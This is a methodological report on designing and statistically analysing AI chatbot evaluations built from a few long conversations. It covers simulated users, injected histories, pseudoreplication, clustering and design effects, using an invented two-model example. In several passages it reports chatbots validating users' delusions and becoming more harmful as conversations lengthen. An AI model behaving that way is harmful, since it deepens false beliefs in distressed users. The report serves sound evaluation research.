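# Designing and analysing AI evaluations built from a small number of long conversations

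## What a long-conversation evaluation is and how its data are structured

In a long-conversation evaluation, researchers hold a conversation of many turns with an AI chatbot, called the evaluated model, and score its replies along the way, instead of grading its answer to a single question. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a conversation is one complete run of turns. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads each reply and gives it a numerical score, for instance for how harmful it is or how far it goes along with a false belief.

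Many of these studies concern mental health, and many are small, with a few dozen conversations and a handful of models. Because the judge scores every reply, even a small study has hundreds or thousands of scores. How strong a conclusion those scores can support depends on how the conversations were produced and how the scores are grouped.

### Why researchers test whole conversations

Interest in long-conversation evaluations comes largely from cases in which harm built up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes two such cases from 2025. In April, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health. In August, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after the chatbot had appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals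 through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person.

A test that sends one message and grades one reply is poorly suited to histories like these. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that some behaviour, such as encouraging a user's dependence, is worrying only when repeated, and some appears only after several turns. Researchers call it drift when the length or content of the preceding conversation changes a model's behaviour. According to Morrin, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations.

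Drift can also be for the better. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same long, delusional conversation to continue. When given more of it, the riskier models tended to become riskier, while the safer ones intervened more firmly. A short test can therefore make some models look safer than they are and others less safe.

### Why the samples stay small

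Human labour is the most obvious limit on the number of conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT both on its website, where ordinary people use it, and through the API, which software uses to query a model. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand and scored each reply for eight behaviours before moving on. The study has 56 conversations, half of them from the website, and lists the small number as a statistical limitation. Grading alone can take a lot of work. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four trained raters each read all 449 replies from fifteen conversations, nearly 1,800 readings in total.

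Computation also adds to the cost, and it grows faster than the number of turns because a model has to process the whole conversation so far to write each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a 20-turn conversation requires the model to process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text in total, and a 200-turn conversation requires 20,100. A conversation ten times as long therefore needs almost a hundred times the processing, although providers can reduce this by storing earlier results. Morrin suspects that such costs help to explain why many tests stop after about five turns.

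Real transcripts would avoid some of this work, but few are available. Moore and colleagues ran a public survey for several months and worked with a support group, but had only 19 usable participants after excluding logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no sign of delusion. Privacy further limits what can be used. For *DelusionEval*, a later test built from this collection, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had eight team members check extracts by hand for identifying details, and kept the extracts to 20 messages because they could not reliably anonymise longer ones. *AI Psychosis* (2026) had no real chatbot conversations from the people it aimed to study, so it built simulated users from their Reddit posts.

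Automation makes it possible to run many more conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540, using language models to play the user and do the scoring. But each conversation lasted only six turns, considerably shorter than the exchanges that prompted the concern.

### Three ways of producing the conversations

In a live design, a second language model plays the human side. Researchers give this simulated user a persona and usually an opening message. The evaluated model replies, the simulated user responds, and they continue up to a set number of turns. Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening messages and 20 turns. The persona, the opening and the simulated user's instructions are fixed, but the evaluated model's replies can change nearly everything after that. If one model suggests seeing a doctor at turn 3 and another praises the user's theory, the first conversation may be about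 appointments by turn 4 and the second about the theory, and from then on the two models are answering different messages.

The evaluated model can affect how long a live conversation lasts. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had produced a clinically relevant safety failure, or after ten turns at most. Later turns therefore come disproportionately from conversations in which the simulated user had not yet found such a failure.

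Simulated users may also not behave like real people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated dialogues with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users struggled to reproduce the friction that real people bring, which could make results too optimistic. Their dialogues were about practical tasks, so the finding may not carry over to users in distress. However, Kirgis and colleagues describe one conversation in which the simulated user behaved implausibly, reporting a ride in an ambulance and then arrival at hospital while apparently typing to ChatGPT throughout.

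Some evaluations use a fixed script instead of a simulated user. Researchers write all the user's messages beforehand and send them in order, whatever the model replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used 16 such scripts of 12 messages each, which move from loneliness or curiosity to a plan for acting on a delusion. Sterna and colleagues sent one script of 30 messages to 15 models.

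When the user's messages are scripted, the evaluated model has no influence on what the user says next. It still influences its own later behaviour, because its earlier replies stay in the conversation and it processes them again at every turn. A script gives every model the same user messages, but the user cannot react to the model's replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended by the third message that the user step away from the chatbot, and the script continued for 27 more messages. A script also does not entirely fix the conversation's length. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the thirtieth message, so the study has 449 replies rather than 450.

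With an injected history, researchers place an earlier transcript before a test message and ask the evaluated model to continue. The model receives the earlier replies in the same format as its own, so it cannot tell them apart by format. Nicholls and colleagues used a conversation of 116 turns, by their count, between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing a vulnerable user called Lee. They placed none of the conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it before each test message.

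The evaluated model influences only the reply it is about to write. Everything before that is fixed, including the chatbot's earlier replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues repeat this at each user message in a real transcript. The evaluated model writes a reply, the judge scores it, and the researchers discard it and return to the original transcript for the next message. The scores therefore follow the course of a conversation in which the evaluated model took no part.

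Injecting a conversation history gives researchers tight control over it but changes what the test measures. Another model's replies may put the evaluated model in a position that it would never have reached by itself. Anthropic injects histories from real conversations with its older Claude models, and says that this tests whether a newer model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

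The method used to produce the conversations can change the scores. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep track of a user's situation, scores were 7.0 points higher when fixed templates supplied the user's information than when a simulated user did. The researchers attribute this to the templates making the information more explicit. Reusing a user's messages from a conversation with a different model also had large effects, raising some scores and lowering others. The benchmark does not measure harm, but these results are a reason for caution when comparing scores from studies that produced their conversations differently.

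### A running example

This report uses the same invented study, with the same numbers, throughout. A team compares two models, A and B. It writes eight scenarios, each with a persona and an opening message, and a simulated user plays each one live. Because a model's replies vary by chance, the team runs three conversations with each model in each scenario. These conversations, called reruns, use the same settings and differ only through random sampling. Each conversation lasts 20 turns, and a judge scores every reply from 0 (harmless) to 10 (severely harmful). That gives 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 conversations and 48 × 20 = 960 scored replies.

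- Scenario 1
  - Model A
    - Rerun 1: turns 1 to 20
    - Rerun 2: turns 1 to 20
    - Rerun 3: turns 1 to 20
  - Model B
    - Rerun 1: turns 1 to 20
    - Rerun 2: turns 1 to 20
    - Rerun 3: turns 1 to 20
- Scenario 2
  - Models A and B, three reruns each, as above
- Scenarios 3 to 8
  - The same again

In a spreadsheet this becomes 960 rows, each with a scenario, a model, a rerun, a turn and a score. One row might be scenario 3, model B, rerun 2, turn 14, score 6.

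Turns are nested in conversations, meaning that each turn belongs to exactly one conversation. Conversations are nested in pairings of scenario and model. Model A's "rerun 1" has no special connection with model B's "rerun 1", because the numbers are only labels. Scenarios and models are crossed, meaning that every scenario occurs with both models. An analyst can therefore compare A with B on each scenario, so that a scenario that draws bad replies from any model counts against both.

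The spreadsheet could look identical if the conversations were produced another way, but it would mean something different because the reruns would share different amounts of text. In the live version, the three reruns of a scenario with one model share a persona and an opening message, then diverge. With a fixed script, they would share all 20 user messages. With an injected history, they would share everything except the reply that the judge scores.

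Readers need a few statistical terms to understand results from such a study. Suppose model A's replies average 4.6 on the harm scale and model B's average 3.8, a difference of 0.8 points.

- **Variance** is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, so if model A's scores typically lie about 2.5 points from 4.6, their variance is about 2.5², or 6.25.
- The **standard error** is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one repetition of the study to the next, and here it might be 0.5 points for the difference of 0.8.
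- A **95% confidence interval** is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, and here, with eight scenarios to compare, it runs from about −0.4 to 2.0.
- The **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least as large as 0.8, in either direction, if the two models did not really differ, and here it is about 0.15.

The interval and the p-value both depend on the standard error, which depends on how many independent observations the analyst assumes the study contains. A standard formula gives a result whether the analyst enters 960, 48 or 8. Entering 960 treats each reply as an independent observation, a mistake known as pseudoreplication that would usually make the standard error far too small.

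## Deciding what the study is a sample of

Whether the analyst should enter 960, 48 or 8 depends on what the team wants to claim. The team therefore needs to define its target quantity, or estimand, first. This is the exact number it wants to estimate, including the population it averages over. "Model A scores 0.8 points higher than model B" does not define a target quantity, because the average could cover all the conversations that these eight scenarios might produce or all those that distressed users might have.

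The target quantity determines the unit of replication, which is what the team must collect new samples of to strengthen the evidence for its claim. The same dataset can have different units of replication, depending on the conclusion the team wants to draw.

### Four claims from one spreadsheet

| Claim | Unit of replication | Number in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B on these eight scenarios | Reruns | 3 for each scenario and model, 48 in all |
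| Model A scores higher than model B on scenarios like these | Scenarios | 8 |
| Language models do this | Models | 2 |
| Users are harmed | People | 0 |

If the claim is only about these eight scenarios, anyone repeating the study would use the same personas, opening messages and models. Only the random sampling of text could change the result, so more reruns would make the estimate more precise. The claim about "scenarios like these" also covers scenarios the team never wrote. A ninth scenario might give a different answer, and rerunning the first eight cannot show whether it would.

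The same data can support one of these claims and leave the other open. Suppose that the differences between model A's and model B's average scores in eight scenarios (A minus B) are 3.3, 1.9, 1.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2, with a mean of 0.8. Suppose also that a conversation's average score has a variance of 1 across reruns of the same scenario with the same model.

For these eight scenarios, the only uncertainty comes from the reruns. Averaging three conversations divides the variance by three. Each scenario's difference is between two such averages, so its variance is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. Averaging the eight differences divides that variance by eight, to 0.083. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.29, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.4. The team can be fairly confident that model A scores higher on these eight scenarios.

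If the conclusion is about scenarios like these in general, the standard error must also reflect how much the difference varies between scenarios. The eight differences have a variance of about 2.0, which already includes the variation between reruns. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives the standard error of 0.5 and the interval from −0.4 to 2.0 reported earlier. The interval includes zero, so model B could still be worse on average across such scenarios.

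With 300 reruns instead of three, the standard error for the eight scenarios would fall to about 0.03. The standard error for scenarios in general would stay at about 0.4, because the team would still have only eight scenarios.

The last two claims go well beyond the study. Two models are very little evidence about language models in general. The study also has no human users, so the judge's score describes a reply but not its effect on a person. Real chat logs do include human users, but usually far fewer users than messages. The logs that Moore and colleagues examined came from 19 users, so for a claim about users the sample size is 19.

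### Pseudoreplication

The term pseudoreplication comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for an effect "with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the measure of chance variation that a test compares the effect with. Which error term is appropriate depends on the hypothesis, so the same calculation on the same data can be right for one claim and wrong for another.

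In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake rot at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres. The researcher fills 16 mesh bags with leaves and puts eight at a single spot one metre down and eight at a single spot ten metres down. A month later, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. That is good evidence that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To learn about depth, the researcher has to spread the bags over several spots at each depth, because the spots are the units and the bags only measure what happens at each one.

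Taking more measurements can make the mistake worse. Hurlbert imagined a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other, and a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A researcher sprays one half and counts beetles in both. With three samples from each half, a standard test wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 30 samples the error rate is 16%, and with enough samples it approaches 100%, because the test gets better at detecting a difference that was there before the spraying. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

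The mistake was common. Of 101 field experiments that used statistical tests, Hurlbert found it in 48.

In a conversation study, the turns are like the bags and the conversation is like the spot. If a model accepts a user's delusion at turn 3, its later replies may well build on it, in which case a run of high scores largely reflects that one event. Treating all 960 scores as independent, with a variance of 6.25 for each model, would give a standard error of 0.16 for the difference between the models and a p-value far below 0.001. That standard error is too small even for the claim about these eight scenarios.

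An analyst who has one conversation per model and treats its successive turns as replicates is committing what Hurlbert called temporal pseudoreplication. Such data can't show how much a second conversation with the same model would have differed from the first. The running example has genuine replicates, but pooling all 960 scores discards the information about how much those replicates vary. Hurlbert called this sacrificial pseudoreplication.

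Pooling can also distort the estimate itself. In another invented example, Hurlbert asked whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, with two plots open to foxes and two fenced off. Pooling the animals gave 61% males under one condition and 44% under the other, a significant difference. Averaging the plots gave 59.5% and 51.5%. Most of the gap came from one plot, which supplied 227 of the 303 voles. The same distortion can occur in a live evaluation if its conversations vary in length, because longer conversations contribute more replies to a pooled average.

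Extra turns still measure each conversation more precisely, although they do not add conversations. Hurlbert praised some unreplicated experiments, in which researchers fertilised whole lakes and convincingly demonstrated large effects with almost no statistical tests. Twenty years later, in a reply to a critic, he added that valid tests exist for certain kinds of unreplicated experiment.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

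Psychologists met a similar problem with words. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. If the analyst allows only for variation between people, the result shows that other people would probably also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It does not show that people read nouns faster in general, because other nouns and verbs might give a different result. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on a statistician's blog, Psychological Statistics, credits Coleman with raising the problem in 1964.

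The name comes from the distinction between fixed and random factors. A factor is a variable with distinct levels, such as person, word, scenario or model. It is fixed if the claim concerns only the levels in the study, and random if those levels represent a larger set. In the running example, scenario is fixed if the claim is about these eight scenarios and random if it is about scenarios like these. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to choose based on the claim.

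This choice can matter a great deal. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, could in extreme cases produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which for a 5% test means at least half the time.

Researchers also tend to accept smaller samples of materials than of people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that most brain imaging researchers would doubt a study that compared five very different people in one condition with five in another, yet many accept an equivalent comparison of images or words. Most readers would probably question a sample of eight patients sooner than a sample of eight scenarios.

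Clark's argument drew early objections, and Stanford University's list of his publications, *Herbert H. Clark*, includes a 1976 reply to comments by Wike and Church. One objection to treating items as random is that some sets of items are the whole population of interest. Someone studying how people read the digits 0 to 9 has not sampled ten digits from a larger set. A company might likewise have a list of eight scenarios that every new model must pass before release. If it only wants to know how models A and B compare on that list, scenario is a fixed factor and reruns are the right unit. Psychological Statistics notes that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error.

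That defence works only if the conclusion is also limited to the listed scenarios. If a team analyses its scenarios as a complete set and then writes about "vulnerable users" or "delusional conversations" in general, it has changed its target quantity between the results and the discussion, and its confidence interval no longer applies to the claim.

Researchers also usually choose their items by hand, so the items are not a random sample of anything. Nearly all the scenarios in studies of chatbot harm are chosen this way. But it is hard to see why hand-picked scenarios should justify more confidence about unseen ones than random scenarios would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population of questions. In the running example, this population might be all the scenarios the team could have written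 with the same aims. The interval then accounts for chance in which eight scenarios the team wrote, but not for a systematic gap between the scenarios researchers imagine and the conversations people really have.

A more technical dispute concerns studies that match their materials across conditions, as the running example does by giving both models the same scenarios. Matching removes a large source of error, but the difference between the models can still vary from scenario to scenario. In the running example it ranges from 3.3 to −1.2. Some researchers have nevertheless argued that after careful matching, the analysis only needs to allow for variation between people. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses the case where only some items show an effect, and notes that thirty years after Clark's paper there was still considerable confusion about how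 to analyse such experiments.

Caution can make a study miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found that Clark's remedy, a test statistic called min F′, was very conservative when the items varied little. Researchers now more often use mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that estimates how much results vary between people and between items.

### When to group scores into clusters

Scores that share something, such as a conversation or a scenario, form a cluster, and analysts can calculate a standard error that accounts for correlation within clusters. A common rule is to do so whenever the scores in a group correlate. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that correlation alone is not enough to decide. People of the same age or gender resemble one another in many ways, as do people in the same American state, yet economists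 routinely cluster by state and not by gender.

Their alternative is to decide whether to cluster by looking at how the researchers designed the study. One reason to cluster is that the researchers sampled clusters from a larger population and then drew observations from within them, so the population contains clusters they never saw. The other is that they tended to assign whole clusters to the same condition. Correlation within a group is not a sufficient reason to cluster.

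In a 2021 talk, Abadie and colleagues described a study in which researchers draw 10,000 people at random from the United States and flip a coin for each to decide who enters a job-training programme. The researchers estimate an effect of 0.058, with a standard error of 0.011. An assistant notices that the data include each person's state and suggests clustering by state. Abadie and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because the researchers sampled people directly, without first choosing states, and flipped a separate coin for each person.

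In the running example, the team uses one model throughout each conversation, so all 20 turns share a condition, which is a reason to cluster turns by conversation whatever the claim. Whether to cluster by scenario depends on what the eight scenarios represent. If they are examples from a wider range, the analyst should cluster by scenario because the range includes scenarios the team did not see. If they are the company's complete release list and both models receive all of them, neither the sampling of scenarios nor the assignment of models is a reason to cluster by scenario.

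Scores at the same turn number might also be similar, for instance if replies near the end of a conversation tend to be worse. A comparison of the two models still does not need clustering by turn number, because the team did not pick turn 14 from a larger set of positions and both models have a reply there.

The difference between nested and crossed factors also matters most at assignment. In the running example, scenarios and models are crossed because every model gets every scenario. If the team had instead given scenarios 1 to 4 to model A and scenarios 5 to 8 to model B, scenarios would be nested in models. Model A might then score higher because its scenarios were more provocative, and no number of reruns could show whether the model or the scenarios caused the difference.

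Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the questions were clustered by passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 percentage points. The design of both tests justifies clustering, but the size of the correction, which statisticians express as a design effect, depends on how similar the answers within a passage are.

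### Why named models are rarely a sample of models

Studies of chatbot harm often compare five or eight well-known models and draw conclusions about language models in general. To treat those models as a random sample, the researchers would have to specify the population, which is difficult. It could be every model anyone has released, every model available this month, or the models people actually use, weighted by usage. In the last case, a few popular chatbots would dominate.

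Researchers do not draw models at random from any of these populations. They tend to choose models that are famous, affordable or easy to reach through an API, and they often include several from one company. Models from the same company may share training data and methods, so a second one probably adds less information than a model from elsewhere. Eight models from three companies could be closer to three independent observations than to eight. Companies also replace their models often, so a sample that was reasonable when the study began may be out of date by the time the study is published.

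Even a random sample of this size would be hard to analyse, because common methods for clustered data work poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, says that when 11 to 20 models are treated as clusters, tests intended to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. It covers 20 models but uses the vignette, a short written situation, as the unit of analysis.

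It therefore usually makes sense to treat named models as a fixed factor and report a result for each. "Four of these five models became more harmful" then describes those five models, which is useful to people who use them. Some general claims don't need a sample of models, because a single model is enough to show that some language model can behave in a certain way.

Claims about most models are harder to support. If an effect is large and has the same direction across models from several companies with different training methods, that is some evidence that other models would show it too. But this assumes that untested models resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the result, and a small p-value does not establish that.

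### Finding the unit in a published study

A reader can usually identify the unit from a paper's abstract, methods and results with these questions:

1. **What is the broadest claim in the abstract or conclusion?** It helps to rewrite the claim as an average over something, such as "the average difference between these two models over all conversations about delusions".
2. **What would a sceptical team need new examples of in order to check it?** If the answer is new scenarios, then scenarios are the unit. Some claims have two: "language models get worse in delusional conversations" needs both new models and new scenarios, and a large supply of one does not make up for a shortage of the other.
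3. **How many of these did the researchers have?** The number is usually in the description of the methods, and it may be much smaller than the number of scored replies in the abstract.
4. **At what level did the conditions differ?** If each model had only one conversation, a comparison between two models is a comparison between two conversations, however long they were.
5. **What sample size did the statistical test use?** If the test used 960 replies and the claim is about scenarios, of which there were eight, the reported uncertainty is probably much too small. If it used conversations, the result may still hold for those eight scenarios.

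## How much information the turns of one conversation carry

The twentieth reply in a conversation adds some information to the first nineteen, but usually less than a reply from a new conversation would. One reply would be enough if every reply in a conversation got the same score, while each would count in full if the scores were unrelated. Real conversations fall between these extremes, and analysts can estimate how strongly the scores within them are related.

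### Two reasons why turns are alike

Replies from the same conversation tend to get similar scores, even when they are as far apart as turns 2 and 19, because some conversations go worse overall than others. For example, one run of a scenario may go badly from the start and average 7 on the harm scale, while a rerun averages 3.

Neighbouring turns may also be more alike than distant ones, a pattern called autocorrelation. Praise for a delusion at turn 8 may carry over to turn 9, but by turn 16 the subject may have changed. Shuffling the turns within each conversation removes this similarity between neighbours but preserves the similarity among all turns of the same conversation.

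Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, separated the two in real chat logs. They studied users rather than models, and classified whether each user accepted the chatbot's last answer, asked for evidence or disputed it. Across 368,644 answers, users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Some conversations contain more questioning than others, so this gap may overstate the carry-over from turn to turn.

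When Biswas and Lin allowed for each conversation's own level, the link almost vanished, at −2.9 points. This method tends to give estimates that are too low when conversations are short, and theirs averaged five exchanges. The estimate was 3.9 points among conversations with at least ten exchanges, and 7.6 points when they tried to correct the bias in those with at least five. All three estimates are far below 25.5 points.

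Shuffling gave a similar result. Users disputed an answer 24.6 percentage points more often after disputing the previous one than after accepting it. With the order shuffled, the gap was still 18.3 points, so about three quarters of it did not depend on order.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, conversations). It is also the correlation between the scores of two turns picked at random from the same conversation. It is 0 if turns from the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different conversations, and 1 if all the turns within each conversation have the same score. In Biswas and Lin's logs it was 0.207.

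The design effect shows what this similarity costs. It is the variance of an average under the actual design, divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. If every cluster contains m observations,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

In the formula for the design effect, the 1 stands for the observation itself, and m − 1 is the number of other observations in its cluster that it correlates with. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent turns that would carry the same information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles their width.

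Even a low correlation substantially reduces the effective sample when clusters are large. At a correlation of 0.05, a 20-turn conversation has a design effect of 1.95, which nearly halves the effective sample. At 0.207, the design effect is 4.9, and the 20 turns carry about as much information as four independent ones.

The formula also sets a maximum for the number of independent turns one conversation can equal, which is 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.375, the maximum is about 2.7. Twenty turns carry as much information as 2.5 independent turns, and 200 turns carry as much as 2.6. The maximum exists because all turns in the conversation share a common level. If turns resembled only their neighbours, a longer conversation would keep adding information, though each turn would add less than an independent one.

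Design effects vary widely between evaluations of language models. Miller's standard errors for the reading test DROP imply a design effect of about 9, so its 9,622 questions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller also examined MGSM, a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages. Its design effect was about 3.5, making its 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

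*Who Gets Named* also shows how an analyst can overcorrect. When each prompt belongs to only one of two conditions, pooling the conditions makes a real difference between them look like variation between prompts. In one comparison, the design effect was 5.35 when pooled and 3.83 when calculated within each condition.

### The running example in numbers

Take model A on its own, with 8 scenarios, 24 conversations and 480 scored replies. The earlier calculations gave its scores a total variance of 6.25. Rounder numbers make the breakdown easier to follow, so suppose from here on that the total is 4.0, made up of three parts:

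- 1.0 between scenarios, because some scenarios draw worse replies than others
- 0.5 between reruns, because conversations from the same scenario differ in their overall level
- 2.5 between turns, because replies vary within a conversation

An average over many conversations reduces each part by a different amount. The study has eight scenarios, so it divides the scenario variance by 8. It divides the rerun variance by 24 and the turn variance by 480. The variance of model A's average is therefore

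1.0/8 + 0.5/24 + 2.5/480 = 0.125 + 0.021 + 0.005 = 0.151

The standard error is the square root, 0.389. Treating all 480 replies as independent would instead give a variance of 4.0/480 and a standard error of 0.091, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

| How the analyst treats the 480 replies | Design effect | Standard error | Effective number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 0.091 | 480 |
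| Clustered by conversation only | 8.1 | 0.260 | 59 |
| Clustered by conversation and scenario | 18.1 | 0.389 | 26 |

Clustering by conversation alone corrects too little for a claim about scenarios in general, because it treats the 24 conversations as independent although each scenario supplied three of them. Two turns from the same conversation share both a scenario and a rerun, so their correlation is (1.0 + 0.5)/4.0, or 0.375. With 20 turns per conversation, clustering by conversation therefore gives a design effect of 8.1.

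Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for such cases. Their example is pupils in classrooms in schools, which have the same structure as turns in conversations in scenarios. The formula adds a term for the turns in the other reruns of the scenario. There are 40 of these, and each has a correlation of 1.0/4.0, or 0.25, with any given turn. The design effect is therefore

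1 + 19 × 0.375 + 40 × 0.25 = 18.1

and the 480 replies are worth about 26 independent ones.

If the claim is only about these eight scenarios, the scenario term drops out of the variance. The remaining variance is 0.021 + 0.005 = 0.026, which gives a standard error of 0.161, well above the naive 0.091. Clustering by conversation gives a standard error of 0.260, which is too small for a claim about scenarios in general and too large for a claim about these eight.

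Lengthening each conversation to 40 turns would reduce the standard error for scenarios in general only from 0.389 to 0.385. Using 16 scenarios with conversations of the original length would reduce it to 0.275.

Real evaluations can differ widely in where their variance comes from. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, ran each of 213 scenarios five times with four systems. On all nine measures, scores varied more between reruns than between scenarios. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found large differences between scenarios on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, but differences ten to a hundred times smaller on MindEval, which uses ten-turn therapy sessions. It attributes this to MindEval applying the same criteria to every simulated patient, which makes difficulty vary much less.

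Swapping the invented variances, to 0.5 between scenarios and 1.0 between reruns, would raise the effective number of turns from 26 to 37, still far below 480. A team needs reruns to know its own figure, because with only one conversation per scenario it can't separate the two kinds of variation.

An effective sample size is also only an approximation. Rutterford and colleagues warn that estimates of the intraclass correlation are often very uncertain, and recommend trying a range of values. With eight scenarios, the uncertainty will be large. The simple formula also assumes clusters of equal size, which may not hold if some conversations end early.

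Rare yes-or-no outcomes need particular care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes putting an effective sample size into the usual formula for proportions as a "first-order heuristic". It cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. One of those four drew such responses in about half of its samples. A single prompt can therefore supply many of the harmful responses in a dataset, and counting each as a separate event would misrepresent how widespread the problem is.

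### When neighbouring turns resemble each other

The usual measure of autocorrelation is the lag-1 correlation, the correlation between each score and the one before it. The calculations above allowed for a level shared by all turns in a conversation, but assumed that neighbouring turns were otherwise no more alike than distant ones. If the lag-1 correlation within model A's conversations were 0.5, the turn part of the variance would almost triple, from 0.005 to about 0.015. The standard error would rise only from 0.389 to about 0.40, because differences between scenarios contribute much more to it.

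Autocorrelation can matter more when researchers ask whether two things go together from turn to turn, for instance whether longer replies are also more harmful. Two series that both change slowly can line up by accident for long stretches. If either one jumps about at random, such accidental runs are unlikely, however slowly the other changes. The correction therefore depends on the product of the two lag-1 correlations:

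effective sample size = n × (1 − product) / (1 + product)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* attributes this formula to Bartlett (1935). The formula assumes that the two series are unrelated and the correlation between turns shrinks by a constant factor with each additional turn separating them. Later versions allow other patterns by adding up the correlations at every distance.

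Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, works through an example with 200 turns. A text measure with a lag-1 correlation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label whose lag-1 correlation is 0.33. Treating the turns as independent gives a p-value of 0.034, which most researchers would call significant. The product of the two lag-1 correlations is 0.264, so the effective sample size is 200 × (1 − 0.264)/(1 + 0.264), or about 117. With that sample size, the p-value rises to 0.11.

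Schessl's simulations support the reasoning about the product. When either series had no autocorrelation, a test that treated turns as independent gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should. When both were highly autocorrelated, the rate reached 71%.

### How many findings survive the correction

Schessl then tested how much this matters in real conversations, using 202 that four German-speaking users had with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. They contained 11,639 turns, 79.1% of them from one user. A language model labelled each reply as manipulative or not and gave it two other labels. Schessl also calculated 66 measures for the turns, such as how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next.

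Average lag-1 correlations for these measures ranged from −0.393 to 0.922. Running totals had the highest correlations, as expected, since each total contains the one before it. The labels were also autocorrelated, possibly in part because the judge saw its own labels for the preceding five turns whenever it began a new batch.

Schessl ran 113 tests for an association between a measure and a label. When Schessl treated all turns as independent, 65 of the associations were significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. Schessl then required each of these to pass both the lag-1 correction and a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole conversations, and 30 of the 65 (46.2%) did not pass both.

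The bootstrap result was decisive in all 65 of these cases, which would have passed with the lag-1 correction alone. Correcting only for autocorrelation can therefore be inadequate for dealing with dependence, because it does not account for differences in level between conversations.

For example, one of the running totals had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turns, which looks like very strong evidence if the turns are treated as independent. Resampling whole conversations gave a p-value of 0.059. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from both series, the correlation fell to 0.024. Most of the association therefore came from differences between conversations' averages rather than from changes within a conversation.

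Schessl does not claim to have identified which kind of dependence caused the failures. The two kinds are hard to separate completely because, when a series changes slowly, conversations with the same long-run average can appear to differ in level.

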